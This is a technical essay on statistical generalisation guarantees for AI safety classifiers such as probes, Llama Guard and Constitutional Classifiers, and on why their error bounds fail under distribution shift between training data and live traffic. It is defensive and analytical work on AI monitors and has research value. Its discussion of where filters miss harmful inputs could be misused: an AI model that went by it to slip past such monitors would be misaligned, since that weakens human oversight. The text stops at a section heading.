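# Generalisation guarantees for learned safety classifiers under distribution shift

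## What a safety classifier is and what a guarantee about it says

A safety classifier, or filter, is a learned function that scores a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, for harmfulness and blocks or flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini) run filters alongside the model because training the model to refuse has not been robust enough against determined users. A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

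Developers estimate both rates on labelled examples written by people, generated by another model, or taken from old logs by staff. Once in service, the filter receives whatever users send. The two sources rarely match, so the estimated rates may not hold in use. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that relates error on a sample to error on the population it was drawn from, has a standard guarantee for the case where they do match.

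Researchers disagree about what can be proved when a safety classifier's live traffic differs from its training data. Some theorists bound the classifier's error using the network's depth and the size of its weights, and assume a limit on that difference. Their critics would rather certify the trained classifier on fresh labelled data, test the live traffic instead of making assumptions about it, or replace classification with formal verification. Much of the disagreement is empirical and concerns whether the bounds give useful numbers for real classifiers and whether the difference is small in practice.

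### Three designs

The quickest filter to build is a prompted language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model paired with a fixed instruction. The operator appends the user's request to the instruction, runs the model and reads the verdict from the reply. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gets a score instead of a verdict by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to two possible continuations, one labelling the request high-stakes and the other labelling it low-stakes.

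A fine-tuned classifier also starts as a language model, but the developer retrains it on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear scoring layer and trained the whole network. *Llama Guard* (2023) presents an early fine-tuned filter. Its input includes the list of forbidden categories, so an operator can change the list without retraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta fine-tuned to detect 13 categories of hazard, from indiscriminate weapons to defamation, in both requests and answers.

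An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the guarded model's activations as input. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the score is the average over tokens of w·x, where x is a token's activation vector and w is a vector of learned weights. The probe adds almost no computation because the guarded model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model filters of comparable performance.

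Probes can be very small. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that a linear probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 86.86 on the test set of WildGuard, a public collection of labelled prompts. F1 is a measure out of 100 that falls with misses and false alarms. Llama Guard 3, with 8.03 billion parameters, scored 76.85. The paper notes that the external models in the comparison had not been fine-tuned on data in WildGuard's style, which gave the probe an advantage.

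Companies mix the designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier. Google has deployed probes in Gemini.

To a theorist, the important property of a classifier design is the range of functions that training could have produced. That range is small and well understood for a linear probe with limited weights, and enormous for a fine-tuned model with eight billion adjustable weights. For a prompted model with a fixed instruction, the range contains only one function.

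### The threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful inputs and flags more harmless ones. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless cases, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. They concluded that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

Harmful requests are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose that one live request in 1,000 is harmful and that a filter has the same two rates as the probe. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 43 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 4% of the requests it flags are harmful.

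Developers therefore guard against false alarms first. When Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds, they gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 to misses, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier filter increased refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced its successor's flag rate to 0.05% of production traffic.

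A threshold achieves its intended false alarm rate only on the harmless inputs that the developer used to set it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) includes a test of ShieldGemma, a fine-tuned classifier from Google, with the false alarm rate held at 1%. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma caught between 80% and 95% of the harmful prompts, depending on their source. When the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it caught between 15% and 31% of the same harmful prompts. Any guarantee about a classifier's error rate therefore has to specify the distribution of inputs it covers.

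### Risk, sampling and margin

Let x be the filter's input (for a probe, a vector of activations), and let y be +1 if the input is harmful and −1 if it is not. Let f(x) be the score minus the threshold, so that the filter flags x when f(x) is positive. The labelled examples come from the training distribution P, and the traffic in deployment comes from the live distribution Q. Both are distributions over pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label.

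The risk of f on P is its expected loss on a random pair from P. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. The empirical risk is the average loss over the m training examples, and the generalisation gap is the risk on P minus the empirical risk.

The standard theory of this gap assumes that each training example is drawn independently from P. Safety data often fit this assumption poorly. For example, McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent situations and then write requests for each one. Requests that share a situation resemble one another, so a thousand of them probably carry less information than a thousand independent draws.

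The margin of f on an example is y·f(x). It is positive when the filter is right, and its size is the distance of the score from the decision boundary. Theorists replace the all-or-nothing count of mistakes with a ramp loss, which depends on a chosen margin γ. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is γ or more, and falls in a straight line in between. Its average over the training sample is the empirical margin error. The ramp loss is never smaller than the count of mistakes, so an upper bound on it is also an upper bound on the error rate. It also has a finite Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input), equal to 1/γ.

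### Measuring how much a class of functions can fit

A developer chooses a filter because it does well on the sample, so a calculation that assumes the filter was fixed in advance does not apply. The theory instead requires uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error is close to true error for every function in a class at once.

Extending the guarantee to every candidate on a short list loosens the bound only slightly. The lecture chapter *Generalization* shows that, with probability 1−δ, the gaps between measured and true error for k functions are all at most √((ln k + ln(2/δ))/(2m)), where m is the number of examples. Kramár and colleagues tried eight instructions for their prompted filter besides the one they kept, which makes nine candidates. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for nine candidates would be 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for one.

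A probe has infinitely many possible weight vectors, so counting them doesn't help. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the class can fit noise. We toss a coin for each of the m inputs and write σᵢ = +1 or −1 for the result. We then find the function f in the class whose outputs best match the coins, which is the one with the largest value of (1/m)·Σσᵢf(xᵢ). The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class on the sample is the average of this largest value over all possible tosses.

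One class of classifiers small enough to work out by hand uses a single fixed score with every possible threshold. Each classifier outputs +1 ("flag") for prompts that score above its threshold and −1 ("pass") for the rest. If the second of two prompts has the higher score, a threshold can flag neither prompt, only the second, or both, but never the first alone.

| Coins for prompts 1 and 2 | Best choice in the class | Match |
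|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | flag both | 1 |
| −1, −1 | flag neither | 1 |
| −1, +1 | flag the second only | 1 |
| +1, −1 | flag both, or neither | 0 |

The four toss outcomes are equally likely, so the complexity is 3/4. With a third prompt that scores higher than both, thresholds match four of the eight sign patterns exactly and the other four in two places out of three, which counts as 1/3 each. The complexity falls to 2/3. It continues to fall as the sample grows, because thresholds can reproduce a smaller and smaller share of the patterns.

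A single fixed filter has complexity 0, because its score on any set of coin flips is cancelled by its score on the opposite set. A class that can produce every pattern of labels has complexity 1, and low training error in such a class is not evidence of low error on new inputs.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a similar calculation for linear scorers f(x) = w·x that doesn't need a list. Let the weight vector have length at most W and every input length at most B. For given coins, the best w points in the direction of the sum Σσᵢxᵢ, so the match is W/m times the length of that sum. Squaring the length produces a term σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ) for every pair of inputs. The coins are independent, so the terms with i ≠ j average to zero, leaving the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, which is at most mB². The average length of the signed sum is therefore at most B√m, and the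 complexity is at most WB/√m. Two perpendicular inputs of length 1, with W = 1, reach this bound exactly, because their signed sum has length √2 whatever the coins, and √2/2 = 1/√2. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is useful because an activation vector can have thousands.

A network has a weight matrix at each layer instead of the linear scorer's vector, and there are two common ways to measure the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector, which is also the Lipschitz constant of the map x → Wx. The two norms can differ greatly. For example, the identity matrix of width 4,096 leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 64.

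### The margin bound

With these pieces the standard guarantee takes one line. Fix a margin γ before looking at the data. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training sample, every f in the class F satisfies

error on P ≤ empirical margin error + (2/γ)·Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where Rad(F) is the empirical Rademacher complexity. *Mathematics of Data Science* proves this for linear scorers. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, state the version for general classes and bounded losses on which it rests, and credit it to a 2002 paper by Bartlett and Mendelson.

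A larger γ shrinks the complexity term, but more training examples then fall short of the margin and the first term grows. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) draws the usual conclusion that a classifier which fits its training data by a large margin should generalise well. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the complexity grows tenfold along with every margin. For a linear scorer, only the ratio WB/γ matters.

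The proof relies on the sampling assumption at several points. One is in bounding the largest gap, over the whole class, between risk on P and average loss on the sample. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most 1/m. Because the draws are independent, McDiarmid's inequality (a theorem about functions of many independent variables, each of which has little effect on the result) then implies that the gap is close to its expected value with high probability. This step produces the square-root term in the bound.

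To bound the expected value, the proof introduces a "ghost sample" of m more hypothetical examples from the same distribution P. The risk on P equals the expected average loss on the ghost sample, so the gap becomes a difference between average losses on two samples. Each training example and its ghost counterpart have the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the expected value, and neither does multiplying each difference by a random sign. These are the random signs used to define Rademacher complexity. The last step, contraction, uses the Lipschitz constant of the ramp loss to replace losses with scores, which introduces the factor 1/γ. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes contraction as the standard tool for this step, and its own proof also requires a ghost sample with the same distribution as the data.

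If we draw the ghost sample from Q instead, the exchange step of the argument fails. The loss on a live example minus the loss on a training example now has an average equal to the risk on Q minus the risk on P. The random signs would cancel that average in the calculation, but users would still experience the difference. The bound by itself therefore implies nothing about Q. More examples from P do not help, because they shrink the complexity and confidence terms but not the difference between the two risks.

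### How live traffic can differ

The probability of a pair (x, y) factors as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y), and shifts are usually named for the factor that changes.

Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of inputs, but not the correct label of each input. Kramár and colleagues deliberately built such a shift into their tests. They set the filters' thresholds using ordinary harmless prompts unrelated to coding, and tested the filters only on coding prompts.

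Label shift changes P(y), the share of traffic that is harmful, but not the distribution of inputs within the harmful and harmless classes. Some label shift is almost inevitable, because developers' datasets contain a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic does. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, balanced their evaluation sets to be half high-stakes and half low-stakes. If nothing else changes, the miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same, and only their weights in the overall error change. If π is the share of live traffic that is harmful, error on Q is π times the miss rate plus (1−π) times the false alarm rate. A filter that flags nothing therefore has an error rate of 50% on a balanced set but only 0.1% when one request in 1,000 is harmful, even though it misses every harmful request in both cases.

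Concept shift changes P(y|x), which is what counts as harmful. For example, Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialised advice, such as medical advice, but a hospital that deploys an assistant for its doctors may want medical answers that another operator would block. Concept shift is hard to detect because the requests can look the same as before and only new labels reveal it.

### The four parts of a guarantee for live traffic

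The error on Q equals the error on P plus the difference between the two. Putting the margin bound in place of the error on P gives the form that any guarantee of this family must take:

error on Q ≤ measured error + complexity + confidence + mismatch.

The measured error is the empirical margin error, and the complexity and confidence terms are those of the margin bound. The mismatch term is any upper limit on how much the risk on Q exceeds the risk on P. The simplest choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The training sample fixes the first three terms. The mismatch term requires either an assumption or data from Q.

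As a running example, a developer has m = 100,000 labelled prompts, inputs scaled to length at most B = 1, a margin γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and one live request in 1,000 is harmful. The confidence term is 1.3 percentage points. For a linear probe with weights of length at most 1, the complexity term is only 0.6 points, but no score can exceed 1, so almost every example falls short of the margin and adds to the measured error. Weights of length up to 10 allow scores up to 10 but raise the complexity term to 6.3 points. The complexity and confidence terms then total 7.6 points, before any measured error or mismatch is added. A filter that flags nothing is wrong on only 0.1% of live requests, so a bound of this size on overall error is too loose to show that a filter is better than one that flags nothing.

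A developer can fix this by bounding the miss rate separately, applying the theorem only to the harmful examples. If half of the 100,000 prompts are harmful, the complexity and confidence terms for the same probe add up to 10.8 points. That figure applies to the developer's collection of harmful prompts, and extending it to the harmful requests that users send requires adding a mismatch term.

If the developer instead labels 100,000 prompts taken at random from live traffic, P equals Q, at least at the time of collection. But only about 100 of those prompts are harmful, so the confidence term for the miss rate rises to 41 points and the complexity term to 200. The bound is then vacuous because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate.

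## The case for weight-norm bounds: how depth and Frobenius norms enter

Linear scorers have a complexity bound that does not depend on the number of dimensions, and weight-norm bounds try to extend this property to deep networks. The bound for linear scorers is BM/√m, where M is the largest length of the weight vector. M replaces the earlier symbol W, which now stands for a weight matrix.

The older approach counts parameters. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) explain in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* that the capacity of a network with hard-threshold units equals its number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. The generalisation gap then scales roughly as the square root of the ratio of weights to training examples. For the 5,377-parameter probe mentioned earlier and 100,000 examples, this rule of thumb gives 0.23, before constants and logarithms. For Llama Guard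 3, with 8.03 billion parameters, it gives 283, which is vacuous.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, object to counting weights on more basic grounds, because standard networks can fit randomly labelled training data. An analysis based only on which labellings a class can produce therefore cannot distinguish the class from the set of all possible functions, and it would predict no generalisation. Yet trained networks often do well on new data from the same distribution. Theorists who work on norm bounds infer that training picks out a small part of the class, which the size of the weights may describe better than their number does.

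A simple example in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) also suggests that depth by itself need not matter. The example is an "ultra-thin" network with one unit per layer. The first layer computes w₁·x, and each later layer multiplies a single number by a scalar and replaces negative results with zero. This network computes the same thing as one unit whose weight vector has length ‖w₁‖ times the product of the scalars' sizes. If that length is at most M, the complexity is of order BM/√m at any depth. A good theory of deep networks should reproduce this independence from depth, but for several years the available theory did not.

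### Peeling off the layers

The bounds cover networks of the form

f(x) = W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))),

where W₁, …, W_d are weight matrices and φ is the activation function, which acts on each coordinate separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z). The last matrix is a single row, because a filter outputs one score. The class contains every such network whose j-th matrix has Frobenius norm at most M_F(j), with no limit on the width of the layers.

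Neyshabur and colleagues bounded the complexity of this class by reducing a network of d layers to one of d−1 layers and repeating the step. Their argument, known as peeling, starts from the definition of Rademacher complexity. Fix the coin flips σ₁, …, σ_m and let h(x) be the vector that enters the last activation. The match between the network and the coins is then

(1/m) · W_d · Σσᵢφ(h(xᵢ)).

The best row W_d points along the vector Σσᵢφ(h(xᵢ)), just as the best linear scorer pointed along Σσᵢxᵢ, so the match equals M_F(d)/m times the length of that vector. We still need to bound the vector's average length over the coins when the lower layers are also chosen to fit the coins.

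Let h(x) = W_{d−1}g(x), where g(x) is the output of the layers further down. Each row w of W_{d−1} feeds one unit and adds (Σσᵢφ(w·g(xᵢ)))² to the vector's squared length. Because the ReLU is positive-homogeneous (φ(cz) = cφ(z) for every c ≥ 0), a row's contribution is its squared length times a quantity that depends only on its direction. The Frobenius norm limits the total of the rows' squared lengths, so the sum is largest when one row points in the best direction and has all of the permitted norm, and every other row is zero. This maximum is the same for any number of units, so the bound does not depend on width. At the maximum, the vector's length is |Σσᵢφ(w·g(xᵢ))|, where w is the nonzero row and has length M_F(d−1).

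It remains to remove φ. Contraction, the tool that earlier replaced losses with scores, does this at no cost for the sum itself, because the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. But the quantity here is the absolute value of the sum. Its largest value is at most the largest value of the sum plus the largest value of the sum's negative. Those two have the same average, since reversing every coin turns one into the other. The bound therefore doubles. (The lecture notes *Theory of Neural Networks* give the general rule that taking absolute values at most doubles a class's complexity.) With φ gone, the sum is w·Σσᵢg(xᵢ), which is at most M_F(d−1) times the length of Σσᵢg(xᵢ). One round of peeling has thus produced

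average length above the layer ≤ 2 · M_F(d−1) · average length below it.

The network has d−1 activations, so d−1 rounds lead down to the inputs, where the average length of Σσᵢxᵢ is at most B√m. Dividing by m gives

Rad ≤ 2^(d−1) · B · M_F(1)⋯M_F(d) / √m.

The factor appears as 2^d in Golowich and colleagues' paper and most later ones. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) gives the same result as a capacity proportional to (1/γ²)·∏4‖W_j‖_F², with a factor of 4 per layer instead of 2 because the number of examples needed grows with the square of the complexity.

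For 12 layers, the factor is 2,048 even when every matrix has norm 1. On the ultra-thin network, the bound is about 2,000 times too large.

Neyshabur and colleagues avoided the doubling for activations with φ(−z) = −φ(z), under a limit on the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit. With these activations, unlike the ReLU, reversing the sign of a unit's incoming weights reverses its output, so the absolute value adds nothing.

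They also gave a small example of why this kind of induction cannot avoid some growth at each ReLU layer. Take two functions with values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three inputs. Their average best match with three coins, in absolute value and before dividing by m, is 1.5. A further layer can take half of the first function minus half of the second, giving (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0). No mixture of the original two functions has these values. When the coins are (−1, −1, +1), both original functions score zero and the new one scores 0.5 in absolute value. Adding the new function raises the average to 1.625, an increase of one twelfth. This is much less than a doubling, but if it recurred at every layer, the growth would still be exponential in depth.

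### Moving the argument inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues kept the doubling and changed the quantity that it multiplies. Let S be the largest value of Σσᵢf(xᵢ) over the class, so that m·Rad is the average of S over the coins. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality says that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms,

m · Rad ≤ (1/λ) · ln(average of e^(λS)).

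Peeling works inside the exponential too. The step that costs a factor of 2 becomes e^|z| ≤ e^z + e^(−z), and the two terms on the right again have equal averages. The lemma that Golowich and colleagues prove for this purpose holds for any non-negative, increasing, convex function in place of the exponential. Each round still doubles the bound, but it now doubles an average that sits inside a logarithm, where doublings add up instead of multiplying. Writing M for the product M_F(1)⋯M_F(d), and rounding the number of doublings up to d as they do, the result is

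m · Rad ≤ (d ln 2)/λ + (1/λ) · ln(average of e^(λZ)), where Z = M·‖Σσᵢxᵢ‖.

For 12 layers, 2^12 = 4,096 has become 12 ln 2, or about 8.3.

The price of the manoeuvre is that the average of e^(λZ) can be far larger than e raised to λ times the average of Z, if Z is sometimes much larger than usual. Here it is not. Reversing one coin changes Z by at most 2MB, and the coins are independent, so Z stays close to its average, which is at most MB√m. The standard inequality for such quantities bounds the second term by MB√m + λM²B²m/2. A small λ makes the depth term large and a large λ makes the fluctuation term large. The two are equal at λ = √(2 ln 2 · d)/(MB√m), where they add up to MB√m·√(2 ln 2 · d). Dividing by m gives Theorem 1 of Golowich and colleagues:

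Rad ≤ B · (√(2 ln 2 · d) + 1) · M_F(1)⋯M_F(d) / √m.

The factor for 12 layers is now 5.1 instead of 2,048, and for 100 layers it is 12.8.

Golowich and colleagues considered using a function that grows faster than the exponential. Its inverse would grow more slowly than the logarithm, which might make the dependence on depth even milder. But the proof would still have to control the function's average at the bottom layer, which is difficult for any function that grows this fast.

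*Data-Driven Deep MIMO Detection* (2026), a paper on separating radio signals that several antennas transmit at once, still applies the peeling lemma to large networks assembled from smaller ones. In *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, Sellke (2023) applied the exponential step repeatedly along a chosen sequence of layers, which often removed the √d factor but kept the product of Frobenius norms. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) uses a different construction and also obtains a factor of about √d, or d when a norm-like constant of the network exceeds 1.

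### What the theorem requires

The activation must have Lipschitz constant at most 1 and be positive-homogeneous. The ReLU qualifies, but tanh does not, because doubling its input does not double its output. The proof needs homogeneity to separate each row's length from its direction. Golowich and colleagues also have a companion theorem that does not require homogeneity. It limits the sum of absolute weights in each row instead of the Frobenius norm, and its depth factor is 2√(d + 1 + ln n), where n is the number of input dimensions.

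The layers must not have biases, the constants that most networks add to each unit before applying the activation. The usual remedy is to append a coordinate fixed at 1 to every input, so that a bias becomes an ordinary weight. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) uses such an augmented input to apply Rademacher bounds to the networks it studies. In a deep network, this can make the bound much looser. In the simplest construction, each hidden layer must pass the 1 to the next, which adds 1 to the square of its Frobenius norm. If a network has twelve layers of norm 1 and inputs of length at most 1, the norms of the first eleven layers and the maximum input length all grow to √2. Together these increases multiply the bound by 64, before counting the biases themselves.

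Neyshabur and colleagues show that if the only limit is on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, networks of three or more layers can fit arbitrarily many points once they are wide enough. Limiting the Frobenius norm of each layer prevents this because it restricts the combined size of all the units' weights.

Finally, the limits M_F(j) must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. In practice, developers let the optimiser move the weights freely and can measure the norms only after training. Substituting the measured norms directly into Theorem 1 would be invalid, because the class would then depend on the sample, and the 1−δ probability applies only to a class chosen beforehand.

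### Norms measured after training

Golowich and colleagues point to a standard fix, which is to prove the bound for a sequence of classes at once. Let class k contain the networks whose product of norms is at most 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3, .... Applying the theorem to each class k with failure probability δ/(k(k+1)) makes the failure probabilities sum to δ, so with probability at least 1−δ the bound holds for every class. After training, the developer measures the product, rounds it up to the next power of two and uses the bound for that class.

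For products of 1 or more, rounding up at most doubles the complexity term. The smaller failure probability affects only the confidence term, and only logarithmically. For a product of 4,096, which belongs to class 12, the confidence term in the running example rises from 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

A ladder for the product of norms alone is enough because multiplying one matrix of a ReLU network by c > 0 and dividing the next by c changes neither the function nor the product. Any network can therefore be rescaled until all its layers have equal norm, as Neyshabur and colleagues show, so a limit on the product is equivalent to a limit on each layer. Without this symmetry, the ladder may have to cover each layer separately. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, for a related peeling bound that also limits the rank of each matrix, using norms measured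 after training adds logarithmic factors and a factor of √d.

The same ladder can also cover the margin γ, because only the ratio M/γ matters, as it did for linear scorers. Bartlett and colleagues' main theorem likewise holds for every margin and every network at once. A bound that used the margin but ignored the norms would be invalid, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out, because doubling all the weights of a 12-layer network multiplies every margin by 4,096 without changing any decision.

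### The running example with deeper networks

Suppose the developer in the running example replaces the linear probe with a small ReLU network that takes the same activation vectors as input. As before, m = 100,000 and B = γ = 1. The table gives the complexity term (2/γ times the Rademacher complexity) for four networks, first with the factor 2^(d−1) and then with the factor from Theorem 1. The last column gives the number of examples needed to bring the Theorem 1 value to 0.1.

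| Layers | Norm of each layer | Product of norms | Term with 2^(d−1) | Term from Theorem 1 | Examples for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 240,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 115 | 0.29 | 820,000 |
| 12 | 2 | 4,096 | 53,000 | 132 | 1.7×10^11 |

Improving the depth factor from 2^(d−1) to √d turns a vacuous bound for 12 layers of norm 1 into one with a term of only 3 percentage points. The gain is small for the three-layer network, because Theorem 1 only reduces the factor from 2² = 4 to 3.04.

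The three-layer network is also the closest of the four to what a developer might use, and its bound is weak. Its complexity term of 15 points and confidence term of 1.3 points add up to about 17 points, before any measured error or mismatch. If the developer bounds the miss rate separately, using the 50,000 harmful examples, the sum of the two terms rises to about 24 points.

In the last row, the explicit depth factor contributes 5.1 and the product of norms contributes 4,096. A hundred layers of norm 1 would have a complexity term of 0.08, smaller than that of three layers of norm 2. The product of norms therefore determines whether the bound is useful, and the explicit depth factor hardly matters after the exponential step. Depth still affects the bound exponentially through the product, which doubles with every extra layer of norm 2. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their sharper,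 depth-free bound has the same limitation, and call the assumption of a bounded product "quite restrictive in practice".

A Frobenius norm of 2 is not large for a matrix, since the identity matrix of width 4,096 has a norm of 64. The norms of real trained filters are an empirical question for later, but they would have to be small for the bound to be useful, because it already requires 820,000 examples for 12 layers of norm 1.2.

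Weight decay, the common training penalty on the sum of all squared weights, controls the product of the layer norms only loosely. If the squared weights of a d-layer network add up to s, that product can be as large as (s/d)^(d/2), which is 4,096 for 12 layers and s = 48. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that when the sum of squares is the only limit, the number of examples needed to learn the class grows exponentially with depth, so the dependence on depth is not just an artifact of the analysis.

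A better proof cannot remove the product of the layer norms, M, from a bound on this class. The class contains the ultra-thin networks, which include single ReLU units with weight vectors of length M. If the inputs are spread evenly over many perpendicular directions, the complexity of these units alone is about BM/√(2m). For 12 layers of norm 2, the complexity term would then be at least 18. Golowich and colleagues prove a general lower bound of the same order, for a suitable choice of data, loss and activation.

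γ = 1 is an unfair choice for a network with large weights. Twelve layers of norm 2 can produce scores of up to 4,096, and if most training examples had margins above about 1,300, the complexity term would fall to 0.1. But scores that large are possible only if each matrix puts nearly all its norm into stretching a single direction, and the successive directions line up. If each of the first eleven matrices instead stretches two directions equally, its spectral norm is its Frobenius norm divided by √2, and no score can exceed 4,096/2^(11/2), or about 91. Even if every training example reached that margin, the complexity term would be 1.45.

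Twelve layers of Frobenius norm 1 have the same problem. If the first eleven matrices each stretch two directions equally, no score exceeds 1/45, and a margin that small raises the term from 0.03 to the same 1.45. For a fixed depth and sample size, the lowest value the bound can take depends on the ratio of the product of Frobenius norms to the product of spectral norms. This is why other theorists tried to base their bounds on spectral norms.

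## Spectral norms, depth-free bounds and transformers

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. The ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so moving the input by a distance δ changes the network's score by at most Lδ, where L = ‖W₁‖⋯‖W_d‖. This makes L an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, and no score, and so no margin, can exceed BL. Unlike the Frobenius bound, a bound proportional to BL/γ measures the margin γ relative to this limit.

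Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound of this kind. With probability at least 1−δ, every network and every margin γ satisfy

error on P ≤ empirical margin error + Õ( (BL/(γ√m)) · (a₁^(2/3) + ⋯ + a_d^(2/3))^(3/2) + √(ln(1/δ)/m) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms of m and of the width h. The correction a_j is the ratio ‖W_jᵀ‖₂,₁/‖W_j‖, and the (2,1)-norm in its numerator is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. For the identity matrix of width 4,096, the (2,1)-norm is 4,096, which is 64 times the Frobenius norm. Only the spectral norms multiply across layers, while the corrections add.

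The 12-layer network with Frobenius norm 2 per layer, whose first eleven matrices each stretch two directions equally, had a complexity term of 1.45 under the Frobenius bound at the largest margin it could reach. If two units carry all the weight in each of those matrices, a_j is 2, and the spectral bound gives 0.50 before the hidden factors are included. Including the proof's constant of 12 and logarithm of the width makes the bound vacuous again.

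Golowich and colleagues point out that the bound also grows quickly with depth. The (2,1)-norm is at least the Frobenius norm, which is at least the spectral norm, so every a_j is at least 1 and the bracket is at least d^(3/2). For 12 layers, the bracket is therefore at least about 42, while the corresponding factor in the √d bound is 5.1. With 100,000 examples and BL/γ = 1, the bound becomes vacuous at 47 layers, even ignoring the hidden factors.

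### Where the d^(3/2) comes from

Bartlett and colleagues measure the size of a function class by its covering number. This is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them on the training sample. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard result, converts covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

The proof starts with a single layer. If the layer's matrix has (2,1)-norm at most a, its output is a weighted average of simple pieces from a fixed set of at most 2h². By a lemma of Maurey, an average of k of these pieces can come within about ab/√k of that output, where b measures the size of the data entering the layer. An accuracy of about ε therefore needs at most k = a²b²/ε² pieces. There are at most (2h²)^k ways to choose them, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most about (a²b²/ε²)·ln(2h²).

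In a deep network, an error at one layer can grow by the product of the later spectral norms before it reaches the score. The list for the whole network combines one choice per layer, so the logarithms of the layers' list sizes add. If the d layers are alike, each is allowed an error of ε/d. The logarithm varies as one over the error squared, so dividing the error by d multiplies each layer's logarithm by d², and the sum over d layers is d³ times the logarithm for one layer at error ε. Rademacher complexity grows with the square root of this sum, so it scales as d^(3/2). When the layers differ, the best division allows more error where a_j is large, which produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2 in the bound.

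### Adding noise to the weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) gives a similar bound with a simpler proof. PAC-Bayes theory covers predictors with random weights. The developer fixes a prior distribution over the weights before seeing the data and picks a second distribution after training. The generalisation gap is then at most of order √(KL/m), where m is the number of training examples and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the prior.

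Here the prior is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around zero, and the second distribution is the same noise around the trained weights. Their divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ², so more noise gives a smaller bound. The margin γ limits how much noise is allowed. The guarantee carries over to the network without noise if, at least half the time, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4.

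Neyshabur and colleagues show that adding a matrix U_j to each W_j changes the score by at most e·BL·Σ‖U_j‖/‖W_j‖, provided that no U_j exceeds 1/d of W_j in spectral norm. A noise matrix of width h has a spectral norm of about σ√h, up to logarithms. The largest permissible σ is therefore proportional to 1/(d√h), and the complexity term becomes, up to constants and logarithms,

(BL/γ) · √(d²h · Σ(‖W_j‖_F/‖W_j‖)² / m).

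Every ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the term is at least (BL/γ)·√(d³h/m). For 12 layers of width 4,096, with 100,000 examples and BL/γ = 1, it is at least 8.4.

Bartlett and colleagues showed that the PAC-Bayes bound never improves on their spectral bound. The lengths of a matrix's h weight vectors add up to at most √h times its Frobenius norm, so the PAC-Bayes bound follows from the spectral one. Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their PAC-Bayes bound with one based on the number of parameters. Even when BL/γ is about 1, theirs is smaller only if each layer's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/d) times its spectral norm. For 12 layers of width 4,096, the ratio of the two norms must be well below 18, but a matrix that stretches all directions equally has a ratio of 64.

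### Removing the explicit dependence on depth
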